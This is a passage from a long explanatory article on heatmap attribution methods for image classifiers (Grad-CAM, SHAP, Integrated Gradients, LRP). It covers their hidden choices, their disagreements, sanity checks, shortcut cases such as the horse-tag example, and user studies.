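Ten features have 1,024 possible combinations, but the number for 10,000 pixels has more than 3,000 digits. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, therefore relies on approximations and shortcuts. One version, KernelSHAP, hides random sets of features and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. For images, the features are usually patches of neighbouring pixels called superpixels. An earlier method, LIME, does much the same but gives the samples different weights.

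The formula doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose both lungs look cloudy and the software hides the left one. It could fill the gap with grey, or with the kind of left lung that usually accompanies a cloudy right lung. That lung would probably be cloudy too, so the score might hardly change. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, which neighbouring parts of an image never are.

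### Looking at the last layers

Grad-CAM works with a layer inside the network instead of with pixels. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images until recently, slides small filters across the picture and produces grids called feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps A¹, A², … from the last convolutional layer and gives each a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the map's Z cells:

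αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂f/∂Aᵏ(u, v)

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(u, v))

Here u and v give a cell's position in the grid. In many common networks this grid has only 7 × 7 cells for an image 224 pixels wide, so the software stretches 49 numbers over about 50,000 pixels. The smooth, rounded blobs in a Grad-CAM picture come from this stretching. CheXNet's heatmaps came from class activation mapping, an older, related method.

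Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class, and averaging the gradients can hide evidence both for and against it. Suppose a single feature map has two cells with values 3 and 1, and the class score is the first value minus the second. The gradients are +1 and −1, their average is 0, and the heatmap is blank even though the score depends on both cells. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 3 and −1 here.

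Grad-CAM has no baseline, and its values do not add up to the prediction. Software usually rescales them to make the strongest point 1, so an X-ray with a pneumonia score of 0.1 can produce a heatmap as vivid as that of an X-ray with a score of 0.9.

### One prediction, different answers

Imagine a network with only two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if there is a cloudy patch in the left lung and 0 if there isn't, and x₂ does the same for the right lung. The pneumonia score is

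f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

so either patch is enough for the highest score. A patient has both patches, which makes the input (1, 1) and the score 1. The baseline is (0, 0), a pair of clear lungs, with a score of 0.

- The gradient is (0, 0). The sum of the inputs is 2, well above the limit of 1, so a slight change in either one has no effect.
- Occluding one patch at a time also gives (0, 0). Without the left patch the score is min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, the same as before, and likewise for the right.
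- Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). Along the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α and the score is min(2α, 1). Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5.
- Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). Whichever patch comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each patch comes first in one of the two orders.

All four calculations are correct. The first two methods produce blank maps because slightly changing or removing one patch would not alter the score. The other two divide the rise from 0 to 1 equally between the patches. But a radiologist who saw a blank map might conclude that the network was ignoring both patches, even though covering both would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

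Now suppose the baseline is the same patient's X-ray from last week, which showed only the left patch. This baseline is (1, 0), and the network already gives it the maximum score of 1. The left patch has not changed, so its Integrated Gradients attribution is 0. The right patch has changed, but its attribution is also 0 because the score stays at its maximum, with a gradient of 0, all the way from the baseline to today's X-ray. The attributions (0, 0) are still complete, since they sum to the change in score, 1 − 1 = 0. The network and today's X-ray are the same as before, but the attributions now measure how much each patch has raised the score since last week.

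Even complete methods with the same baseline can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two of them on min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every point between the baseline and the input. Shapley values give each input half, because changing either one alone leaves the score at 0. They call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

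### What counts as nothing?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for recognising objects, since it contains no objects and networks normally give it a score near zero. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. A pixel that matches the baseline gets a score of exactly zero, however much the network relies on it. This could matter in chest X-rays. A collapsed lung can leave an area of air beside it, which looks dark, and a black baseline would give that area low scores even if the network had used it to detect the collapse.

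Sarpong and Commey also report that switching from a black baseline to an average one can reverse the signs of most scores for the same image. They do not count this as an error as long as researchers state their baseline, because each baseline sets up a different comparison. That standard is reasonable for researchers, but a radiologist looking at the heatmap may not know that anyone chose a baseline.

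Occlusion involves a similar choice. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) shows this with networks that detect floods in satellite radar images. The study varied the size and shape of the covered patches and filled them in five ways. Three of the fills were the lowest value in the image data, a typical value for land without water, and shuffled pixels from the same patch. These choices alone could produce contradictory maps. Smooth water looks dark in radar images, so covering a field with the darkest value might make it look flooded.

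Covering part of an image also makes the change in score hard to interpret, because the network was probably never trained on images like that. If the score drops when a grey square covers part of a lung, the square may have hidden evidence of pneumonia, or the network may respond unpredictably to grey squares. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also depend on artificial images, with Integrated Gradients using partly faded images and Shapley values using patchworks of the image and the baseline.

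### Compared with which class?

Whoever makes a heatmap also has to choose which class's score to explain. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the questions people ask about a heatmap by whether they compare classes and by how broad those classes are. A pointwise question concerns one class ("why husky?"), while a contrastive question compares it with another ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Both kinds can also be asked about broader groups ("why dog?" or "why car and not truck?"). A map that highlights fur texture might explain why the network chose husky over shih-tzu, but not why it chose dog over cat.

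One way to answer a contrastive question is to explain the difference between two scores, f_A − f_B. With Integrated Gradients, this means subtracting the map for B from the map for A. Suppose the wheels in a photograph add 0.3 to the scores for both "sports car" and "convertible", while the roof adds 0.2 to the first and takes 0.1 from the second. A map for "sports car" alone would highlight the wheels most, but in the contrastive map the wheels have a value of 0 and the roof has a value of 0.3. A radiologist who has noticed a cloudy area and wonders whether it is pneumonia or fluid is also asking a contrastive question, and a map for pneumonia alone may highlight an area that raises both scores.

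Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods on four networks by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how the class scores changed. They adapted some methods to the kind of question being tested. An earlier method by three of the four researchers did best on all four of their new measures. This may be a real advantage, but it needs independent confirmation. They also conclude that broad groups are easier to explain than single classes, because the scores for groups were higher. This is less certain, since each measure has its own formula, so the scores are not directly comparable.

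A heatmap is ambiguous without its method, baseline and contrast class. A viewer who sees a bright patch over the left lung may not know what change the brightness measures or which alternative the software used for comparison.

### Choices that nobody states

Unlike Elisha and colleagues, who start with what people want to know, Sarpong and Commey start with what the methods calculate. They sort the methods by five choices and trace many known failures to an unstated choice.

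| Choice | What it settles | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Two "Shapley values" for one prediction can differ |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Scores can vanish or change sign |
| Path | Which images lie between the baseline and the input | The same total can be divided differently |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered images the software tries | Scores may reflect behaviour on unrealistic images |
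| Conservation rule | How a method passes the score back from layer to layer | Some rules give credit to an input that has no effect |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. When two methods give different results, they recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing baselines and definitions of absence, and then measuring the sampling error. They count only the differences that remain as real disagreement. They also propose a ten-item checklist for publications, which includes the class score, the baseline and any rescaling of the colours.

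The checklist would let a reader work out which question a heatmap answers, but not whether anyone is asking it. Few radiologists, for example, want to know how a score would change as an X-ray faded in from black. A full description of a method also does not guarantee that its maps reflect what the network has learned. Checking that requires separate tests.

### Different maps from real networks

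Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They were concerned when methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs, but not when only the raw numbers differed, since methods use different scales. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

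Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on several kinds of data. For 1,449 photographs, they measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, but 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP.

The first figure compares how the maps rank every pixel, so two maps could both be bright over the dog in a photograph and still have a low correlation. The second compares a few large superpixels, and LIME and KernelSHAP are nearly the same calculation, so their agreement gives little extra reason to believe either of them.

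In a small network that assessed criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This fits the idea that the two pairs measure different things. The first pair measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, and the second estimates how much each feature contributed to the score.

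Molnar applied three methods to a photograph of a dog sitting behind a book. A network had classified the photograph as a greyhound. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. The network might really have used something near the book, even though that looks absurd. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar contrast for networks that detect malaria. On an image of an infected blood cell, Grad-CAM marked broad regions, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP marked fine detail, which in one network was scattered far beyond the infected part.

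Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the network that assessed defendants. When people saw a disagreement, they often preferred a method because of its theory or recent publication, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreement, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample was small and this part of the study used bar charts, but there is no obvious reason why heatmaps would make the choice easier.

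In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 computer-vision workshop paper, Somani and Prasad write that many researchers who use heatmaps to train programs to outline objects rely on a single method and ignore disagreement between methods. They often choose Grad-CAM because it is popular and easy to use. To compare two maps, Somani and Prasad divided the area that both highlighted by the area that either highlighted. For Grad-CAM and LIME, the result was often below 0.4 on a standard set of photographs. If the two highlighted areas are the same size, a value of 0.4 means that about 57 per cent of each overlaps the other.

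Somani and Prasad propose combining several maps and giving more weight to those that agree with the rest. The combined maps matched the objects' outlines better on two of three sets of images. This is useful for drawing outlines, but, as they acknowledge, matching an outline does not test faithfulness. If a network recognises a bird by its perch, a faithful map will match the bird's outline badly. Combining methods that measure different things also makes it harder to say what the resulting colours mean.

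### Where, but not what

Even if everyone agreed on a method, a heatmap would show only which parts of the image affected the network's score. As *CE-FAM* (2025) notes, users have to interpret the highlighted pixels themselves. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the network responded to cloudiness, the edge of a rib or a tube on the chest. If there is a sign of disease there, a radiologist will naturally assume that the patch marks it.

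Fine detail in a heatmap can suggest which features a network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of damaged spots had positive scores and the centres had negative ones, so they inferred that the network relied mainly on the edges. This is a reasonable guess, but it still needs a test, such as blurring the edges.

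Heatmaps also leave out how regions combine. In the example of the two lungs, either patch was enough for the highest score. Another network might require both patches, with the score x₁ × x₂, and a third might take the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. For a patient with both patches, the four methods give these scores:

| Network's rule | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
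| Either patch is enough | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Both patches are necessary | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| The score is the average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values produce the same heatmap for all three networks, although removing one patch would leave the first network's score unchanged, reduce the second's to zero and halve the third's. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

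Occlusion distinguishes the three rules here, so someone who knows what each method calculates can learn from the differences between methods. With more than two regions, though, covering them one at a time would also miss many combinations. Some methods score pairs of features, but a 224 × 224 pixel image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, far too many to draw over a photograph.

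## Do heatmaps show what the model has learned?

Developers often use heatmaps to check whether a network has learned a shortcut, such as recognising the hospital from a marker in the corner of a chest X-ray. A heatmap that highlights the marker is evidence of this shortcut only if the developer can rule out other explanations. Networks can also respond to markers that were absent from their training data, and some heatmap methods highlight bright or sharp-edged things almost regardless of the network.

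### The horse and the tag

The best-known success for heatmaps involved PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two models trained on it to recognise horses, cars, trains and other things. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that classifies a picture from a statistical summary of its small patterns. Both were highly accurate.

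The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the score for a class among the neurons that contributed to it, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the pixels. The pixel scores add up to the class score.

For one photograph of a horse, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag naming the picture's source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues looked more closely at the collection, they found that about a fifth of the horse pictures had these tags. Nobody had noticed that the tags were distinctive of the horse pictures.

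They then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the classifier's horse prediction but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Because reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that sorts them into groups. For the classifier's horse pictures, it found one group of heatmaps that highlighted horses and riders, one that highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two that highlighted the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The program also revealed a fault in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software adds at the edges to make a picture square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly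 plain blue. Changing it strongly affected the network's output.

Other researchers drew stronger conclusions from the case. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggests that, in an extreme case, the explanation of a single test image can expose a shortcut like the tag. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), researchers trained another neural network on the same collection, found high scores on the watermark in a horse picture, and concluded that their network relied on it too. The workflow is still in use, and *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the horse analysis to demonstrate its tools. However, besides producing a heatmap, Lapuschkin and colleagues had changed the tag and seen the model's answer change.

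### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network has learned something else, or nothing. They proposed two randomisation tests to check this.

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. At each stage they made a new heatmap for the same picture and compared it with the original heatmap.

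In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared heatmaps for this network with heatmaps for one trained on the true labels. If a method produced the same heatmaps of CT scans for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, for example, it could not have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

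The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels, which produces clear, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

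Comparing such maps with the output of an edge detector helps explain why they can look convincing. An edge detector marks the places in a picture where brightness changes suddenly, without using a network or training data. Its output looked strikingly like the maps from some attribution methods, especially Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An outline of a bird appears where the bird is, so it looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird".

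Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible after several stages of scrambling, but the signs of the scores had changed. A rank correlation that included the signs fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began, while one that ignored them reflected the similarity a viewer would see.

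The shape remains because both formulas multiply by the pixel values. With a black baseline, even a random network's map of a white digit on a black background is blank outside the digit.

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the designers of Integrated Gradients, had already objected to an earlier paper by Adebayo's team on these grounds. They argued that the method had seemed insensitive to the network only because the analysis ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels whose scores were zero by choice of baseline. When they corrected for both, the scores for a trained and a random network were uncorrelated. This is a good defence of the scores but a weaker one of the heatmaps, which often show only the size of each score, not its sign. Sundararajan and Taly wanted more work on how viewers interpret the difference.

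### Can the test itself mislead?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result of a randomisation test depends on the pictures used. A standard picture of a handwritten digit is blank apart from the digit. A good heatmap for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond to it because there is nothing else in the picture. Similar heatmaps would then not be evidence for or against the method.

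They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to the first of two lists, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient did the same.

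So Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, at least on tasks designed to bring out the difference. It is still unsafe for ordinary photographs, where it can give the same convincing picture for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores the model. But they doubt that the randomisation test can do much more than rule out such methods, because both methods passed the test on their tasks.

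Another problem is that the test rewards noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method returning random speckles would get an excellent score, since two sets of random speckles are never alike. Gradient maps are often speckled, which may partly explain why they did well.

Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful heatmap should sometimes change little when layers are scrambled. The test scrambles layers from the output backwards, so the early layers remain intact for most of it. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't either, so the lake should be dark in the heatmap before and after scrambling. In some networks, connections that skip over layers carry so much information past a scrambled layer that even the class scores hardly change.

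Binder and colleagues used a different test, in which they covered the highest-scoring regions with a blurred copy of the image and measured the effect on the prediction. The ranking was very different, with Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of LRP clearly outperforming the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This test changes the image instead of the network, and a method that does well on one kind of test can do badly on the other.

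*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) fixes problems with the randomisation test in two ways. One version scrambles the layers nearest the image first, and averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before making comparisons. Averaging reduced the speckle that had raised the scores of gradient-based methods, so they did worse. The gap between the best and worst methods also narrowed, but only from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a similarity scale in one network. The other version scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the heatmap's scores become, so it does not need to compare two pictures.

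These repairs make the test fairer, but even a perfect score would show only that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, not that it highlights the right things.

### A watermark that meant nothing

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the reasoning behind the horse case by adding watermarks to photographs. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection, using a translucent logo as the watermark. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so a network could use it as a shortcut. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help identify the animal. The third version had no watermarks. Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks on each version and measured how well they ranked dogs above cats, with a score of 0.5 equivalent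 to guessing.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded images had learned the shortcut. They scored 0.92 when the watermark was still associated with dogs, but only 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on balanced images did about equally well in every test.

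Clark and colleagues then prepared each test image with and without the watermark and made heatmaps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and Deconvolution (a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation). For each heatmap, they divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average importance across the whole image.

If heatmaps show what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the networks that used the shortcut than for those trained on balanced images. Instead, it was around 2 when the watermark was in the test image and around 1 when it was not, regardless of which images the network was trained on.

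Clark and colleagues summarised this with R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a given factor accounts for:

| Method | Watermark in the test image or not | Confounded or balanced training | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

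A developer looking for shortcuts needs heatmaps to distinguish confounded from balanced training, but this difference in training accounted for at most 3 per cent of the variation. The effect was in the right direction but far too small to notice in a single heatmap. The figures in the last column are higher because networks that had never seen a watermark gave it *more* importance than the others did, so a developer who picked out the networks with the brightest watermarks would have suspected the wrong ones.

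Clark and colleagues think the methods mostly respond to salience, or how much something stands out in the picture. An edge detector and raw pixel brightness, neither of which involves a network, also gave the watermarked area a high ratio. When Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, the networks learned just as well. But the watermark now lowered the importance of its area with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and with Integrated Gradients for two of the three kinds of network.

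This reversal probably comes from the formulas. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the baseline, and Adebayo and colleagues note that LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient times input under certain conditions. If the baseline is zero, a bright watermark is far from it in the usual encoding and close to it in the reversed one. The explanation of a photograph can therefore depend on whether the software stores white as 1 or 0, which few people looking at a heatmap would expect.

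Clark and colleagues found that lightness behaved like watermarks. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in pictures whose overall lightness they had altered. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had been a clue during training.

Clark and colleagues' results call for caution, partly because they used only the size of each score, which discards the signs that Sundararajan and Taly considered essential. They tested only one type of network and did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods that had passed the randomisation tests. The ratio also doesn't show whether the cat or dog received more importance than the watermark.

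Some of the heatmaps that highlighted the watermark may have been faithful. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 on the balanced ones, so the unfamiliar logo probably affected their predictions. Networks trained on balanced images may have used the watermark to correct for its effect on the fur underneath, much as a medical model can use age to correct a blood pressure reading. In both cases, a heatmap could correctly show that the watermark affected the score, but a developer would be wrong to infer that the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

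The horse case therefore looks weaker as evidence for heatmaps, but its conclusion still holds. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as Lapuschkin and colleagues, and with those settings the heatmaps highlighted the watermark even when it was uninformative. A highlighted watermark alone would have been poor evidence, but the edited photographs established that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark.

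The neural network's map for the same horse picture highlighted the horse and rider. This counts in favour of the heatmaps, because it shows that the watermark's salience was not enough to make it dominate every map. But a Fisher vector classifier and a neural network are very different kinds of model, so the comparison is less clear than one between two networks with the same design. The conclusion in *How Much Can I Trust You?* needs evidence beyond the highlighted watermark, such as a fall in the horse score when someone removes the watermark.

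Researchers can build these checks into a study from the start. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms, compares them with a map that uses no network and marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. It also tests heatmaps made for networks with random weights. To find out whether a network uses a lesion, the study fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, then does the same to regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If filling in the lesion lowers the network's score more than filling in the other regions, the network relies on the lesion more than on ordinary tissue.

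### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, but it can highlight a part of the image that has no effect on the prediction. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau) demonstrated this with a network that had some weights permanently set to zero, so that the lowest 54 rows of a 224-row image, about 24 per cent of the area, could not influence the output. The network still learned to classify photographs fairly well, with the right answer among its top five for 87 per cent of them.

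They then made images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the hidden strip. They scored each heatmap from 0, if it highlighted nothing in the hidden strip, to 100, if it highlighted only the hidden strip. Grad-CAM averaged about 22 and a related method, EigenCAM, more than 50. Of the eight methods they tested, only HiResCAM scored 0.

Grad-CAM's fault comes from giving each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map has the value 3 in a cell at the top of the image and 2 in a cell at the bottom, and the class score depends only on the top cell. The gradients are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by this average and gets 1.5 at the top and 1 at the bottom, although the bottom cell has no effect on the score. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gets 3 and 0.

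Few real networks have a strip that they cannot use at all. But Grad-CAM does the same averaging for any network that uses a pattern in one part of the image and ignores it in another. If a chest X-ray network used cloudy patches only in the lungs, Grad-CAM might still highlight one below them. A radiologist could not tell from the heatmap that the network had ignored that patch.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

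Some attribution methods can mislead even when they work as designed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Two models each take a single input, t. The baseline is 0 and the real input is 1. Model f returns t unchanged. The output of model g rises steadily to 2 at t = 0.5, then falls steadily, reaching 1 at t = 1 and continuing to fall beyond that.

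| t | 0 (baseline) | 0.5 | 1 (real input) | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(t) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. A complete method must attribute the whole difference to t, the only variable, so the attribution is 1 for both. But raising t from 1 to 1.1 raises f by 0.1 and lowers g by 0.2. If t were income and the output were a loan score, a borrower might conclude from the positive attribution that earning more would raise the score, which would be true for f but false for g.

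An attribution of zero can be just as misleading. If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 at the real input, the attribution is 0, even though the output is still changing quickly there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the results. The values alone do not justify that conclusion.

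The theorem generalises the example. Choose any two ways in which a model might behave near an input, such as rising or falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution alone. Let p be the chance that the rule correctly identifies a rising model, and q the chance that it correctly identifies a falling one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

p + q ≤ 1

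Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof builds a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution by adjusting how they behave further away, as with f and g. Any rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its real value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the person is asking about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the models under consideration are varied enough to include ones that behave in either way near the input and have simple bends elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

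The theorem does not apply to linear models, because each feature has the same effect everywhere, so its effect between the baseline and the input is also its effect at the input. Nor does it apply to infinitesimal changes if the person uses the gradient, which correctly gives 1 for f and −2 for g. The gradient is not guaranteed to be right for larger changes, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail even for tiny ones, because they still depend on the distant baseline.

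The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method was much better than guessing.

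The image results are less damaging than they sound, because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature. People do not usually read a heatmap one pixel at a time, and changing one pixel rarely affects a prediction much. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but these experiments do not show how often a bright region would mislead someone about a real network.

### Changing the image instead

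Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out whether a feature matters, for example, a developer can try random values near the real one and see whether the output ever moves by more than some amount ε. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the developer tries n values within a distance δ, the chance of detecting a feature that matters is

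1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

The developer reports only changes that actually happened, so there are no false alarms. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in one pixel can move the output by 1 per cent, and L is 1. Then 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five runs detect the effect with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent requires about 20,000 runs.

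A developer who suspects that a network relies on a particular feature can check with far fewer tests than trying every combination of pixels would require. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the whole tag from some pictures and added it to another. To check a chest X-ray network, a developer could cover the hospital's marker on a few hundred images, paste it onto others, and compare the scores.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results of tests on edited images depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether researchers measure the score for the predicted class or the correct one. Sometimes no neutral replacement is available. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) deals with networks that recognise AI-generated pictures, where using an image generator to paint over a region would add the traces that the network detects. Covering same-sized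 regions elsewhere, as in the mammogram audit, at least shows how much of the change in score comes from the editing itself.

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap describes only how the model treated one image, so it offers little guidance about images that differ from it. The heatmap of the tagged horse could not show that the classifier would label a tagged Ferrari as a horse, or what it would do with a tag in another corner. Running the model on altered images also makes up for this limitation. A developer could learn much of what heatmaps do show by sorting test images into those with and without a tag and comparing the model's answers.

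The developer has to think of the tag first, and heatmaps have helped most with this step. The grouped heatmaps drew attention to the aeroplane padding, which nobody had suspected, and changing the padding then confirmed the fault. But if heatmaps mainly highlight whatever stands out, they will reveal bright logos and sharp edges more readily than faint or widespread clues. When Clark and colleagues made overall lightness the shortcut, their networks' scores fell from 0.97 to 0.64 once lightness no longer went with the label. That shortcut was spread over the whole picture, so there was no particular region for a heatmap to highlight.

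## Do heatmaps help people, and can that be known without testing them?

A radiologist can misread a faithful heatmap, and an imperfect one might still draw attention to a fracture that everyone had missed. To find out whether heatmaps help, researchers can give people a task, show heatmaps to only some of them, and compare how well the two groups do. These user studies take time and money, so many researchers use scores that a computer can calculate instead.

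### Tasks about the program and tasks about the picture

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps and divides their tasks into two kinds. In tasks about the AI, people might predict a network's answer, judge how often it is right, or say whether it relies on a watermark. In tasks about the image, they name the object or make the diagnosis themselves, with the network's help. Developers mostly do the first kind of task, and radiologists mostly do the second.

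Of the 47 studies that compared people's performance with and without heatmaps, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find, for example, that heatmaps helped with some images and made no difference with others.

Heatmaps helped more often in tasks about the AI itself, especially finding its faults. People who saw heatmaps were more likely to notice that a network relied on something it shouldn't, and they got better at predicting the mistakes this caused. Professional developers said in interviews that heatmaps helped them form and test ideas about which features a network used.

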